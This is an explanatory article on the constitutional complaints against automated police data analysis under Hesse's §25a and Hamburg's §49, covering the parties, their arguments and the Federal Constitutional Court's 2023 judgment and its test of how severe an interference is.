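# Bijan Moini, the GFF and the constitutional complaints against police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

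## The two police laws, hessenDATA and the people who challenged them, 2017 to 2020

In 2019 and 2020 two groups that included lawyers, journalists and activists asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to strike down police laws in the federal states of Hesse and Hamburg. Both laws allowed the police to link their databases with software and search them for connections between people, which is known as automated data analysis. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights, GFF), a Berlin organisation that litigates for basic rights, coordinated the complaints, and its lawyer Bijan Moini was responsible for the Hamburg case. On 16 February 2023, in *Automated data analysis* (2023), the court held the wider of the two powers in each law unconstitutional but accepted that the police may in principle use such software.

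### The rights behind the complaints

The complainants relied above all on the right to informational self-determination, which dates from a dispute over the Census Act of 1983. The Act provided for a headcount and for questions about religion, education, occupation and housing. In its *Decision on the constitutionality of the 1983 Census Act* (1983), the Federal Constitutional Court derived the right from the general right of personality (Art. 2(1) with Art. 1(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution). The right allows people to decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their own data. The state may limit it only for an overriding public interest.

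The Federal Constitutional Court (1983) upheld the census questions on condition that the state added procedural safeguards. It objected to the clauses on passing the answers to other authorities, including one that let officials compare them with the civil registers. So from the start, the right to informational self-determination governed how the state could share data it had already collected. Police analysis software raises the same issue on a larger scale.

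Under the rule of purpose limitation, the police may use data only for the purpose for which they collected it, unless a separate law justifies a new one. As the Federal Constitutional Court reads the rule, the authority that gathered the data may reuse it for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, even if only as a lead in a new investigation. Use for a different purpose depends on a test called "hypothetical recollection", which is whether the police could lawfully collect the data again, by equally intrusive means, for the new purpose. If a judge allows a wiretap to stop a bombing, officers might later use the recordings to prevent a murder, but not to find a bicycle thief, because no judge could have allowed a wiretap for that.

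Stricter rules apply to data from bugged homes and hacked computers. Each reuse requires an acute danger or at least an identifiable one, meaning that specific facts indicate what kind of harm may occur within a foreseeable time and which persons are involved. Applying all these rules requires knowing where each record came from, and the judges observed that in practice the police would have to label their data.

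A law that interferes with a basic right must also be proportionate. It must have a legitimate purpose, be suitable for advancing that purpose, and be necessary, meaning that no gentler means would work equally well. It must also be proportionate in the strict sense, meaning that the interference must not be too severe relative to the interest the law protects. The deeper the intrusion, the stricter the conditions the law must set. The dispute over the Hesse and Hamburg laws was mostly about strict proportionality, and so about how deeply a search through data the police already hold can intrude on people.

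### How hessenDATA works

Hesse bought the program Gotham from the US software company Palantir in 2017 and ran it under the name hessenDATA. The state created the legal basis for it in 2018. The law's explanatory memorandum argued that police data was scattered across many unconnected systems, each with its own purposes, users and types of data, so that signs of coming crimes went unnoticed. It cited the NSU, a neo-Nazi group whose murders across Germany had exposed how poorly police forces shared information.

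Three databases fed the platform automatically. POLAS, the police information system, held law-enforcement data. ComVor, the case management system, covered every matter the police handled, so it included data on witnesses, victims and people who had only filed a complaint. CRIME-ST stored what the police call "preventive" data, for use in future investigations. The platform copied the relevant records from all three and synchronised them at regular intervals. According to Hesse's interior minister, this also ensured that deletion deadlines carried over.

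The police also used material from investigations, namely extracts from seized mobile phones, their own telexes (a kind of internal e-mail) and telephone traffic data, which records who contacted whom and when. The traffic data included the results of cell-tower queries, which list the phones connected to a mast in a given period. Officers could, case by case and within the limits of other laws, request and add data from other states, the federal government or abroad, as well as the content of wiretaps and recordings from private homes. Data from social networks required a prior court order, and the platform could not fetch it because the police network had no direct internet connection. The minister said that the police used no data from the domestic intelligence services.

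An officer could technically reach hessenDATA from any police workstation in Hesse, but only specially trained staff, most of them criminal investigators, could open and use the records. The system sorted users into groups with different access rights according to the unit they worked in. These restrictions came from an internal concept of roles and rights and did not appear in §25a, the provision that authorised the analysis.

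The fuller German text of the judgment, the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* (2023), records that the police had issued five general orders authorising their own use of the platform by June 2019. Each order covered a type of crime rather than a single investigation, and the main fields were terrorism and organised and serious crime. According to the Hessian data protection commissioner, they issued no more after that, and the platform was still running on those five orders when the Court took up the case.

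At the oral hearing on 20 December 2022, the Hessian interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to the platform and that the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. Of these, 12,000 were to prevent listed offences before any specific danger existed (the prevention power) and 2,000 were to avert a danger (the danger power). Six in seven cases therefore rested on the power that the Court later rejected. In a statement to the Court, the Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, had cited a similar press figure of 15,000 uses a year, or about 60 per working day, and inferred that hessenDATA had become an everyday tool. The ministry's figure is hard to reconcile with the idea of an instrument for rare emergencies, although it doesn't show how serious each case was.

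### The wording of §25a and §49

§25a of the Hessian police act (HSOG), the first provision of its kind in any German state, took effect on 4 July 2018. Its first paragraph allowed the police to process stored personal data with an automated application for data analysis in "justified individual cases", but did not define that term. It then set out two alternatives, joined by "or".

The first, the prevention power, covered the "precautionary" combating of offences in §100a(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, the list of crimes for which investigators may tap telephones. The Hessian legislature adopted the list without the Code's other conditions for a wiretap, and it did not require any danger to exist.

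The danger power was narrower and applied only when the police were averting a danger to the existence or security of the Federation or a state, to a person's life, limb or liberty, or to property of significant value whose preservation was in the public interest. Hesse also allowed its use where equally serious damage to the environment was to be expected.

A second paragraph described what the software could be for. The police could

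- establish relationships or connections between persons, groups, institutions, organisations, objects and things;
- filter out insignificant information;
- match incoming information to facts they already knew;
- analyse the stored data statistically.

The list was not exhaustive, because the German text introduced it with the words "in particular". The paragraph also did not limit the methods officers could use to pursue these aims. A third paragraph left the decision to set up or substantially change such an application to the head of the authority or a delegate, who had to consult the data protection commissioner beforehand, or afterwards in urgent cases.

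Hamburg copied most of this into §49 of its act on police data processing (PolDVG). The provision is part of the *Gesetz über die Datenverarbeitung der Polizei und zur Änderung weiterer polizeirechtlicher Vorschriften* (2019), published in the state's law gazette, the Hamburgisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, on 23 December 2019, and it took effect the next day. The differences were small, but some mattered later. Hamburg's police could use only data from "police filing systems", whereas the Hessian law referred simply to stored data. Hamburg's law also required the processing to be "necessary" for one of the two purposes and omitted the clause on environmental damage. During the legislative process, Hamburg replaced the word "analysis" (*Datenanalyse*) with "interpretation" (*Datenauswertung*), mainly to make clear that it did not intend to use self-learning algorithms that assess content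 on their own. It also added a duty for the state government to report to parliament.

Two other provisions of the Hamburg act help show how far §49 reached. §1 defines the precautionary combating of crime as both preventing offences and preparing to prosecute future ones, so the police could run an analysis merely to be better equipped for a later prosecution. §50 regulates the *Rasterfahndung*, a dragnet search in which the police obtain lists of people from other bodies and compare them by computer. For that the police need a danger to the state or to life, limb or liberty, search criteria fixed in writing beforehand, and a judge's order. §49 required neither a judge's order nor written criteria, and its prevention power did not require a danger either. Unlike a dragnet search, §49 covered only the police's own files, but those already contained a great many people whom nobody suspected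 of anything.

Hamburg never used its power under §49. By its own account the city had made no attempt to build a platform like hessenDATA, and when Bavaria signed a framework contract with Palantir that other states could join without a tender of their own, Hamburg did not decide whether to join. The complaint against §49 was therefore about what the law permitted, while for Hesse the Court could also ask how the police worked in practice.

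### The complainants and their lawyers

Normally a person who objects to a state measure has to go through the ordinary courts before turning to the Constitutional Court. This makes little sense for secret measures, because most of those affected never find out. The Constitutional Court accepted this decades ago in a case about secret surveillance of post and telephones. It reasoned that people who do not learn of an interference cannot challenge it, and must therefore be able to challenge the statute itself. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Klass and Others v. Germany* quotes the passage.

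Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the GFF, told Constanze Kurz and Elina Eickstädt in the interview *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* (2026) that complainants in the data analysis cases need not prove that the police have analysed their data, but must be able to argue that they face a heightened likelihood of it. In theory anyone can file a constitutional complaint, but the Court received 4,722 of them in 2025 and accepts only a small share for decision. The GFF, founded in 2015, specialises in what it calls strategic litigation, choosing cases that can settle a question of principle beyond the individual dispute.

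The need to show a heightened likelihood helps explain who the complainants were. In Hesse the GFF worked with the civil-rights association Humanistische Union, the local group Datenschützer Rhein Main and the computer scientists' forum FIfF. They filed the complaint on 2 July 2019. The Humanistische Union's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Polizeigesetz und Verfassungsschutzgesetz Hessen eingelegt* names four of the seven complainants: the journalist Franz-Josef Hanke, who chaired the association's Marburg branch; the lawyer Seda Başay-Yıldız; Klaus Landefeld, a board member of the internet industry association eco; and Silvia Gingold, a retired teacher. According to the GFF's *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*, the domestic intelligence service had watched Gingold since her youth because of her anti-fascist activity. The judgment lists only five complainants against §25a, without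 naming them. The law professor Tobias Singelnstein represented all five, and the GFF's Sarah Lincoln also represented one of them.

The Hamburg complaint reached the Court on 20 November 2020. Its backers were the Humanistische Union's Hamburg branch, the Kritische Jurastudierende (a group of law students), the association of democratic lawyers VDJ and the journalists' union dju. The Left party's group in the state parliament, the Linksfraktion Hamburg, welcomed the complaint in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen das Hamburger Polizeigesetz* (2020). The publicly known complainants are the defence lawyer Britta Eder and the journalists Sebastian Friedrich, who worked freelance for the broadcaster NDR among others, and Katharina Schipkowski of the newspaper *taz*. Friedrich had researched the militant far right, and both he and Eder had professional reasons to be in touch with people of interest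 to the police.

According to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*, Sebastian Golla, then a junior professor at the Ruhr University Bochum, wrote the complaint. He also represented all six complainants. Moini coordinated the case for the GFF and was additional counsel for one of the six. He had a similar role in the challenge to Bavaria's intelligence law, where the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) lists him as counsel for one of three complainants, alongside the law professor Matthias Bäcker.

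Moini, born in 1984, worked for three years at a commercial law firm before joining the GFF as an in-house lawyer in March 2018. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's *Bijan Moini* gives his present title as Legal Director and dates his leadership of the legal team from autumn 2021. Ulf Buermeyer's *CV* shows that Buermeyer was Legal Director from October 2020 to May 2023, so Moini did not hold that title when the Hamburg complaint was filed or at the hearing. Moini's books for general readers include *Der Würfel* (The Cube, 2019), a novel about artificial intelligence, and *Rettet die Freiheit!* (2020), which German Stories translates as "Rescue Freedom! A Wake-up Call in the Digital Age".

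Both complaints attacked new powers of the domestic intelligence services as well as police data analysis, which was not the main target in Hamburg. The Hamburg press release, the Humanistische Union's *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen Trojaner-Einsatz durch Verfassungsschutz und Predicitive-Policing-Befugnisse der Polizei in Hamburg*, opens with spyware. In it, Moini called the complaint a test case, referring to the use of such "trojans" by intelligence services, which the federal government was about to extend to the whole country. The Bundesverfassungsgericht separated the proceedings only on 8 November 2022, six weeks before the hearing, so the judges considered §25a and §49 separately from the intelligence powers.

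## The arguments of the complainants and the two states, 2019 to December 2022

The complainants in Hesse and Hamburg made largely the same case, and both groups revised it as the Constitutional Court decided related disputes. The Hesse group supplemented its July 2019 complaint in May 2021 and September 2022, and the Hamburg group supplemented its own in December 2020 and September 2022. The State Chancellery, the office of the state premier, answered for Hesse, and the justice ministry for Hamburg. The Court also took evidence from the federal data protection commissioner and those of the two states, none of whom defended the laws.

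Singelnstein (2022) replied for the Hesse group in a brief of 23 September 2022 and began by narrowing the case. He withdrew the challenge to §15b and §15c HSOG, the provisions on police spyware, although the Humanistische Union and its partners had listed this "Hessentrojaner" before hessenDATA when they announced the complaint. He also dropped his objections to two clauses of the state's intelligence law and to the oversight rules attached to a third. By then, he noted, the State Chancellery accepted that the complaint was well founded on several intelligence powers, including the use of informants and the tracking of mobile phones, but it made no such concession on §25a.

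### Old data and new knowledge

Much of the dispute was about whether linking data that the police already hold is an intrusion in its own right. If it is not, purpose limitation and the test of hypothetical re-collection are sufficient safeguards. The complainants argued that an analysis differs in kind from the reuse of a single record. As Singelnstein explained, a record that means little in one database can gain meaning once software joins it to records from others. The police may then act against someone because of a connection that was not in any of the original records.

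Singelnstein relied on two lines of case law. The Court had already set strict conditions for dragnet searches, and he treated these as the minimum for §25a, which he and the federal commissioner considered even more intrusive. In 2020 the Court ruled on "data mining" under §6a of the federal Counter-Terrorism Database Act, which describes the permitted analysis in terms similar to those of §25a. The Court required factual signs that a specific danger to high-ranking legal interests was emerging before such analysis could be used to avert dangers. The Hesse complaint predated that decision, so the group included it in its supplement of May 2021.

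Both states replied that the software did nothing fundamentally new. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Hesse's State Chancellery said hessenDATA brought together data that the police lawfully held, with the connections already recorded in it, and displayed them intelligibly. The Chancellery said the software was meant to make work within a defined body of data faster and more effective. Hamburg compared an automated search to an officer's targeted look into a file, and said it was not unusual for such a look to raise new suspicions. The city's interior senator had told the state parliament that the police wanted to find matches and relationships between cases that might otherwise be missed, much as detectives used to do themselves.

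This defence is strongest in a case like the NSU murders, where officers may miss a series of killings although the evidence is already scattered across their own systems, and no detective can read millions of records by hand. But the same argument weakens the comparison with looking into a file, because software that finds what officers could not adds to what the files contain. The explanatory memorandum to §25a promised that the police would recognise connections and patterns of behaviour beyond what they could previously discover, and with them people's future criminal or dangerous conduct.

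### Which data, and about whom

Neither law limited the amount of data or the methods of analysis, and §25a did not confine the police to their own files. Singelnstein argued that they could analyse any data they could lawfully collect or obtain from other authorities and private companies. That included public posts and photographs from social networks, for which Hessian law set no particular threshold. Such material usually shows a person's friends and relatives as well. Combined with wiretaps and entries from the residents' register, it could in some cases reveal almost all of someone's private life.

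He expected the pool of data to grow. Under the "Polizei 20/20" programme, 20 German police authorities planned to replace separate files with a common "data house" that some 320,000 police employees could access. Hamburg's narrower wording, "police filing systems", also worried the complainants there, because the police could add to those systems under fairly lax conditions.

The State Chancellery argued that an analysis would not reach an unlimited number of people with no connection to police work, because the police may not collect personal data without a reason. Singelnstein replied that the case management data covers many people who have given the police no cause to suspect them. The Hessian commissioner agreed and pointed to the cell-tower queries, which had produced millions of records, mostly about bystanders. His Hamburg counterpart raised the same objection to §49, because the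 city's "police filing systems" also included case management records.

Hesse also argued that its practice was much narrower than the complainants feared. It said that access to the platform was restricted and that someone had to enter data from social networks by hand. The State Chancellery added that comprehensive personality profiles were impossible because nobody was recording a person's movements and utterances over a long period. Singelnstein replied that manual entry does not limit how much officers enter, and that a single analysis can reach far back into the past.

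He also cited the Court's April 2022 judgment on Bavaria's intelligence law, in which the judges assessed the severity of interference by what a law makes legally and practically possible, regardless of what the authorities currently do. This was a strong reply to Hesse, because the police could relax their internal access rules without a new law.

### What counts as a "justified individual case"

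The complainants accepted that the police could analyse data to protect life, limb, liberty or the security of the state, provided there was at least an identifiable danger. The prevention power required only a "justified individual case" and the aim of preventing an offence on the wiretap list. The complainants argued that this list included offences against less important interests, and others that make mere preparation a crime, so the police could use the software to prevent someone from just preparing another act. To tap a telephone, investigators must also show that the offence is serious in the particular case, but neither state had adopted that condition for data analysis.

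Both governments answered that the threshold was higher than it looked. Hesse read the law as requiring factual indications of a potential offence, and argued that the more valuable the threatened interest, the less certain the police had to be. It said an initial suspicion, the low threshold at which German investigators open a case, would normally suffice. Hamburg argued that its law required facts pointing to an impending offence, because officers could not tie an analysis to a particular crime without reliable knowledge of what was likely to happen.

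Hamburg also argued that its prevention power covered only preventing offences, not preparing to prosecute future ones. This is hard to reconcile with §1 of the same act, which defines the precautionary combating of crime as both.

The Hessian commissioner had inspected how the police used hessenDATA. In his evidence, he reported that they used it in broad operations and projects on whole fields of crime, without tying each use to specific facts in a single investigation. He also warned that if an initial suspicion were enough to allow its use, the police could investigate past crimes under a law meant for prevention and so avoid the Code of Criminal Procedure, which had no comparable provision. He wanted the law to require officers to write out their reasons for each use.

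Singelnstein also objected to who controlled the list. The federal parliament, the Bundestag, writes §100a(2) of the Code and regularly amends it. If §25a refers to whatever version is in force (a "dynamic reference"), then each time the Bundestag adds an offence so that investigators may tap telephones, the Hessian police gain a new reason to analyse data without any vote in the Hessian parliament.

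In Singelnstein's view, a legislature that authorises an interference with a basic right must itself weigh that right against the competing interests. With a dynamic reference, it may be that no legislature does so, because the Hessian parliament weighed only the version it knew and the Bundestag has no reason to think about Hesse's software when it changes the rules on wiretaps. §25a did not make clear whether it meant the current list or a fixed one, and the Hessian and federal commissioners shared these doubts.

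### Data from wiretaps and bugged homes

Where an analysis drew on wiretaps or bugged homes, the complainants also invoked the privacy of telecommunications and the inviolability of the home. The Hesse group added the right to the confidentiality and integrity of IT systems, which protects people against state hacking. The State Chancellery considered these rights protected because §20 HSOG, the general provision on further use of police data, already contained the rules on purpose limitation and hypothetical re-collection of data.

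Singelnstein agreed that §20 applied to §25a and did not dispute that special thresholds governed data from the most invasive measures. But in his view, those thresholds dealt with the original intrusion and could not make up for the low threshold for the analysis, which was a further intrusion. He also pointed out that §20(9) expressly allowed the police to use case management data for such analyses, so the courts could not save the law by reading a restriction into it.

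In one of Singelnstein's examples, software might infer a person's state of health from a hoarse voice or a cough in a recorded conversation, giving significance to details that nobody had cared about when the police recorded it. He admitted that it was unclear whether the police's program could do this. The example shows how much §25a allowed in his reading, but it is not evidence of what happened in Hesse.

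The Hamburg commissioner pointed out that data from different sources is subject to different thresholds, and that a platform merging the sources would have to reproduce all of them. He thought this would be technically demanding and, given how many queries there could be, a problem in practice.

### Suspicion from software that nobody can check

The Hamburg group, whose case Moini coordinated, made a separate argument about complex algorithms and systems that work partly on their own. It feared that such a system might link someone to a crime because of a faulty record or a biased pattern. That person may never learn of the analysis, and a judge who cannot follow how the software reached its result will struggle to correct it. The group therefore argued that legal protection could be effective only if an independent body examined the technology before it was introduced and continuously afterwards.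 It also demanded safeguards to ensure that the analyses met a minimum standard of quality.

Hamburg denied that §49 permitted such systems. The legislature had rejected predictive policing, which uses software to forecast crime, and the justice ministry asked the Court to read the word "interpretation" accordingly. The city's data protection commissioner doubted this reading because §49 did not specify which methods the police could use.

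The ministry also defended the absence of technical requirements by arguing that a legislature may keep its laws open to new technology. But if §49 was open in this way, the choice of one noun would do little to keep out the next generation of software. In Hesse, Singelnstein suspected that the State Chancellery might not yet have recognised what machine learning could do with police data.

### Finding out about an analysis and contesting it

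Both groups objected that the laws gave people no right to learn of an analysis, whether by notification or on request. They wanted a judge to approve each analysis, or at least stronger powers for the data protection authorities and complete logs. They also criticized the lack of rules on how long an analysis could last and when the police had to delete the results.

The State Chancellery pointed to Hesse's general data protection law, which requires informing people, logging searches and correcting or deleting data. The police had also developed a deletion policy for hessenDATA and taught it in training courses. The commissioner could lodge objections and issue warnings. Hamburg also relied on its general rules. It considered the power at most moderately intrusive and therefore thought more detailed rules unnecessary.

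Singelnstein examined the Hessian safeguards and noted that the police had to notify people only where a special provision required it, and none did for §25a. The logs made searches technically traceable, but officers did not have to give specific reasons for using the data. The Hessian commissioner added that the right of access could be read as covering only the source systems, not the results of an analysis. The police had consulted him only on their general orders, and he had no power to restrict or stop the processing.

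The commissioner proposed mandatory inspections, regular reports and a judge's approval at least for analyses using wiretap or cell-tower data. Singelnstein supported this as a first step and reminded the Court that its own case law required inspections no more than about two years apart.

The lack of notification was also relevant to the admissibility of the complaints, which both governments questioned. Hesse argued that the complainants should first have gone to the ordinary courts, which could have clarified what §25a meant. Singelnstein invoked the exception for secret measures. He added that an administrative court needs a concrete event to rule on, and that a request for information would not reliably have revealed one because the law allowed so many exceptions.

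### The hearing of 20 December 2022

The Federal Constitutional Court heard the complainants, both state governments and the three data protection commissioners. The computer scientist Constanze Kurz appeared for the Chaos Computer Club. According to the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the judges asked how anyone monitored compliance with the limit to "justified individual cases" and made clear that they thought the law contained too few limiting criteria.

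They also asked repeatedly whether the police could comply with the legal limits at all. It emerged that the data was not labelled by origin. This damaged Hesse's defence more than any of the hypothetical examples, because the State Chancellery had relied on purpose limitation to restrict the use of wiretap data, and officers can hardly apply that rule without such labels.

Hesse's representatives assured the judges several times that the police used no artificial intelligence. The GFF replied that the Court was reviewing the legal provisions, which the participants themselves had described as "open to technology", and that the police could later introduce whatever they did not yet use.

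The hearing also indicated how many people an analysis might affect, since a single cell-tower query yields about 100,000 records. Hesse's interior ministry nevertheless maintained that nobody in the case management data was "uninvolved". This is true in the sense that everyone recorded there had something to do with a matter the police handled, including the victim of a burglary and the neighbour who reported it. These were the people the complainants had in mind. The GFF warned that a shared address or football club could be enough for the software to link two people.

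## The judgment of 16 February 2023

The First Senate of the Constitutional Court gave its judgment eight weeks after the hearing. It held the prevention power in both laws unconstitutional because the power was very broad and the police could use it on very slight grounds. To reach that result, the judges worked out a test for any German law on police data analysis. Under this test, they compare how deeply the permitted analysis can intrude on people with how strict the conditions for using it are.

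### Why analysing old data is a new interference

The Federal Constitutional Court held that when the police run an analysis, they interfere with the informational self-determination of everyone whose data they use, not only the people the software flags. They reuse the data beyond the occasion on which they collected it. The software can also produce knowledge that no single record contained, so an analysis can intrude more deeply than the original collection did.

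The judgment settled the argument over whether the software did anything fundamentally new. The judges agreed with the two states that the police ordinarily combine information from different sources. But they observed that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, and could process only a limited amount. Analysis software is meant to remove that limit. The Court considered this a legitimate aim, but thought that purpose limitation alone might then protect people too little, because the police could obtain profiles of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no manual search would have produced.

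Both laws passed the first three parts of the proportionality test. The Court accepted that they had a legitimate purpose, that data analysis was suitable for achieving it, and that no less intrusive means would find the same leads equally well. It referred to Hesse's account of ever larger and more varied streams of data in cases of terrorism, extremist violence and organised crime. The remaining part was strict proportionality, which required the Court to assess how severe the interference was.

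### What makes an analysis more or less intrusive

Severity depends mainly on which data the police may use, how much of it, and by what methods. A legislature can therefore control it through the way it drafts the law. These are the main factors in the judgment:

| | Less severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Data that the state's own police collected | Data from intelligence services, other bodies or social networks; a platform connected to the internet |
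| People | Suspects and their close contacts | Witnesses, victims and others who gave the police no cause |
| Kind of data | No biometric data, nothing from wiretaps or similar intrusions | Large stores of telephone traffic data with long retention periods |
| Loading | Officers add files by hand for each analysis | Whole databases flow in automatically |
| Access | A few qualified officers, for precisely defined purposes | Many users, for loosely defined purposes |
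| Search | Starts from a search term tied to known facts | Looks for statistical anomalies, with no suspect |
| Results | Simple matches, or dangerous places | Machine ratings of how dangerous a person is |
| Software | A fixed number of matching steps that people can retrace | Self-learning, error-prone or too complex to check |

Open searches worried the judges because they reverse the usual order of an investigation. Normally the police start with facts that point to a person and then look for more. In an open search, the software first finds an unusual pattern and the police then turn to whoever fits it, which increases the risk for people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. The Court ruled out searching large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless the police have specific grounds in the individual case or the law limits the methods. It considered it a mitigating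 factor that the software compares most people's data within seconds and that nothing further happens to them if it finds no match.

The Court's remarks on artificial intelligence go beyond anything Hesse said its police were doing. According to *Artificial intelligence in court*, from the Bavarian research institute for digital transformation (bidt), this was the first time the Court had taken an extended position on the police's use of algorithms and AI. The judges reasoned that a self-learning system can refine the profiles officers give it or create new ones, and then rate individuals, as in predictive policing. The further such a system moves from its original programming, the harder it becomes to find and correct its mistakes. If the software comes from a private company or a foreign state, outsiders might also manipulate or read the data unnoticed.

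The Court noted that automation could prevent discrimination as well as amplify it. It allowed the police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. It added that even software with fixed rules can be too complex for its users to check.

### The scale of conditions

The conditions that a law must set rise with the severity of the interference:

- **Serious interference** requires both an identifiable danger and a particularly weighty legal interest. Such interests include life, limb and liberty, the existence or security of the Federation or a state, and infrastructure that is vital to society. The same standard applies to most secret surveillance that reaches deep into private life.
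- **Less serious interference** requires only one of the two. The police may act on an identifiable danger to prevent offences of merely considerable weight, or on weaker grounds to protect a particularly weighty interest.
- **Purpose limitation alone** may be enough if the analysis reveals no more about people than officers could realistically find by hand, only faster, or if it merely identifies dangerous places. Even then, the police may not analyse personal data without any grounds.

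The judges did not say how many restrictions move a law from serious to less serious interference. Brodowski's criticisms in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis* (2024) include the test's complexity and the ambiguity of the balancing, although he also credits it with giving legislatures some guidance. The criticism is fair, because a parliament that bans biometric data but allows automatic loading cannot be sure which category its law falls into until the Court reviews it.

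To see how the scale works, suppose a woman sees a traffic accident and gives the police a statement, which goes into the case management data. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* mentions such a witness to show how easily an uninvolved person can end up in an analysis. Suppose also that three states have three different laws.

If a state's law limits neither the data nor the methods of analysis, the software might connect a witness to a drug dealer who once lived at her address and rate her as a possible accomplice. This is a serious interference with her rights, so the police may run such an analysis only if, for example, specific facts indicate that identifiable people are likely to try to kill someone in the foreseeable future.

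The second state keeps case management data in the pool. But it excludes data from wiretaps, bans self-learning systems and ratings of people, and requires each search to start from a name, vehicle or telephone number in a current case. The search results may still include the witness, for instance because the suspect's car was in the same accident. If the Court considered this interference less serious, the police could run the analysis when facts pointed to an impending series of serious burglaries, or on weaker indications when lives were at stake.

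In the third state, officers can only enter a name and see which files contain it. The witness appears only if an officer types in her name, and the officer learns only what he could have found by reading the files for an afternoon. Purpose limitation may then be enough. Under it, the officer would still need a specific lead before using her statement in an unrelated investigation.

### Why §25a and §49 failed

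Both provisions resembled the first of these laws in that they did not distinguish between suspects and bystanders or specify which databases the police could connect. Hamburg's reference to "police filing systems" changed little, because the police could create new filing systems at short notice and fill them with data from other authorities, private bodies or abroad.

General rules on purpose limitation might have narrowed the pool of data, but it was unclear how far they applied. Hamburg's representative said at the hearing that one could read §49 as an exemption from them. Hesse's interior ministry argued that, from a criminological point of view, nobody could ever rule out that a record might help prevent a serious crime. On that reading, a rule requiring a specific lead excludes almost nothing.

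The permitted methods were just as broad, since the wording covered data mining, open searches, self-learning systems and machine ratings of individuals. The Court saw no significant difference between Hamburg's "interpretation" and Hesse's "analysis", and §49(2) still listed aims that require data mining. Under either law, the police could create comprehensive profiles of people, groups and whole social circles "with a single click".

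Hesse's best defence was that its police did much less than this. At the hearing, the ministry explained that each analysis began with an offence on the wiretap list, or at least with facts suggesting one. Officers then assessed whether similar offences were likely to follow. This approach suits crimes that people commit in series. DW's *German court says police use of crime data tech 'unlawful'* (2023) cites a Hessian official's example, in which police arrested a suspected bomber of cash machines after hessenDATA showed that a particular car had been near several of the crime scenes.

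The Court found gaps in this practice. For certain fields of crime, the police assumed in every case that more offences were imminent, without examining the individual case. They also treated all the data on the platform as suitable for every analysis. Because they had not published their approach, nobody outside the police could review it.

But the law would have failed even if the police had applied it flawlessly. As in the case on Bavaria's intelligence law, the judges assessed how severely a provision interferes with rights by what it legally permits, and they also disregarded the limits of the police's current software. This standard is demanding because a law can fail over uses that nobody plans.

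Because the interference was so severe, the laws had to set the strictest conditions, and limiting analysis to "justified individual cases" fell far short of that. Hesse's interior minister had told the state parliament that an individual case meant a "procedure or project linked to an investigation". The Court accepted that the statutory phrase ruled out purely speculative searches, but found that it did not require an identifiable danger.

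The preparatory offences on the wiretap list were a further problem because a risk that someone will commit one does not necessarily put anyone in danger yet. The law would therefore have to require an actual danger in each case. Both prevention powers also extended to preparing future prosecutions, again without requiring any danger. Hamburg disputed this, but the judges rejected its claim because of the definition in §1 of its act.

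The two governments pointed out that the Court had accepted case-by-case assessments in other security laws. The judges responded by citing the law on the federal counter-terrorism database. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Extended data use (“data mining”) pursuant to the Counter-Terrorism Database Act* (2020) had struck down one sentence of §6a but let the section's third paragraph stand. That paragraph also mentions the individual case, but it additionally requires facts suggesting that someone will commit a terrorist offence, and the Court reads it as requiring an identifiable danger.

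### Which rules parliament must write

A state may still allow analysis before an identifiable danger exists, but only if its law makes the interference substantially less severe. The Federal Constitutional Court divided the drafting between parliament and the authorities. Parliament itself must

- determine which databases may feed the platform and how far this may happen automatically, or ensure that a published regulation sets general criteria;
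- exclude data from bugged homes and hacked computers, and admit data from other serious intrusions only where it offers a specific lead for averting a comparably serious danger;
- ensure that the police label or separate such data before the analysis starts;
- restrict access to qualified officers, unless the pool of data is very small from the outset;
- rule out self-learning systems and set basic limits on automation.

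Further restrictions, such as a ban on rating people, count in a law's favour only if parliament lays down at least their essentials.

The authorities may work out the technical details, which change too quickly for legislation. They must write general rules for individual cases, document them and publish them. The Court insists on publication because vague police powers usually become clearer as people sue and courts interpret them. Few people sue over a secret analysis, so published rules have to make up for some of the missing court review. Data protection officers can also check the police against these rules. The judges thought Hesse's internal concept of access rights could in principle be a suitable safeguard, but it did not count because no law required it.

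Effective oversight also depends on written reasons for each analysis. Given the number of analyses, independent commissioners and the police's own data protection officers may share the work and rely on random checks.

All these drafting duties concern analysis before an identifiable danger exists. The Court expressly left open whether parliament must also limit the data and methods used when the law requires an identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest.

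### The orders

The Court declared Hamburg's prevention power void with immediate effect, since nothing suggested that the police there planned to use it in the near future. It declared Hesse's power incompatible with the Basic Law but kept it in force until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. The judges justified the extension by citing the provision's importance for police work and the fact that the Hessian police had not used its broader possibilities, though this restraint did not make the provision constitutional.

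During that time, the police in Hesse could use the prevention power only if specific facts supported the suspicion that someone had committed an offence listed in §100b(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which covers particularly serious crimes and is narrower than the wiretap list. The circumstances also had to suggest that similar offences would follow and endanger life, limb or the security of the state. Officers had to explain in writing why these conditions were met and why the data they used was suitable. They could not use information from bugged homes, hacked computers, wiretaps, traffic data, long-term observation, undercover officers or informants.

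The Court based the conditions on what the Hessian police said they were already doing, and stressed that the conditions did not predetermine the new law. Each state had to reimburse two thirds of its complainants' costs.

### What the complainants did not win

The Federal Constitutional Court found the rest of both complaints inadmissible. A complainant must show in sufficient detail that a violation of basic rights is possible, and the judges found that the two groups had done so only for the threshold of the prevention power. They therefore did not decide whether the laws protected sufficiently weighty interests, whether people had adequate means of learning about an analysis and contesting it, or whether the rules on purpose limitation were sufficient. The court's press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), covers the inadmissible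 claims in two sentences.

The court also found inadmissible the Hamburg group's claim that safeguards for complex algorithms and AI were missing. Many of the same concerns appear in its severity test, where errors, discrimination and opaque software all count against a law. The complainants thus influenced the standard but did not obtain a ruling on which safeguards the police need before they use such software.

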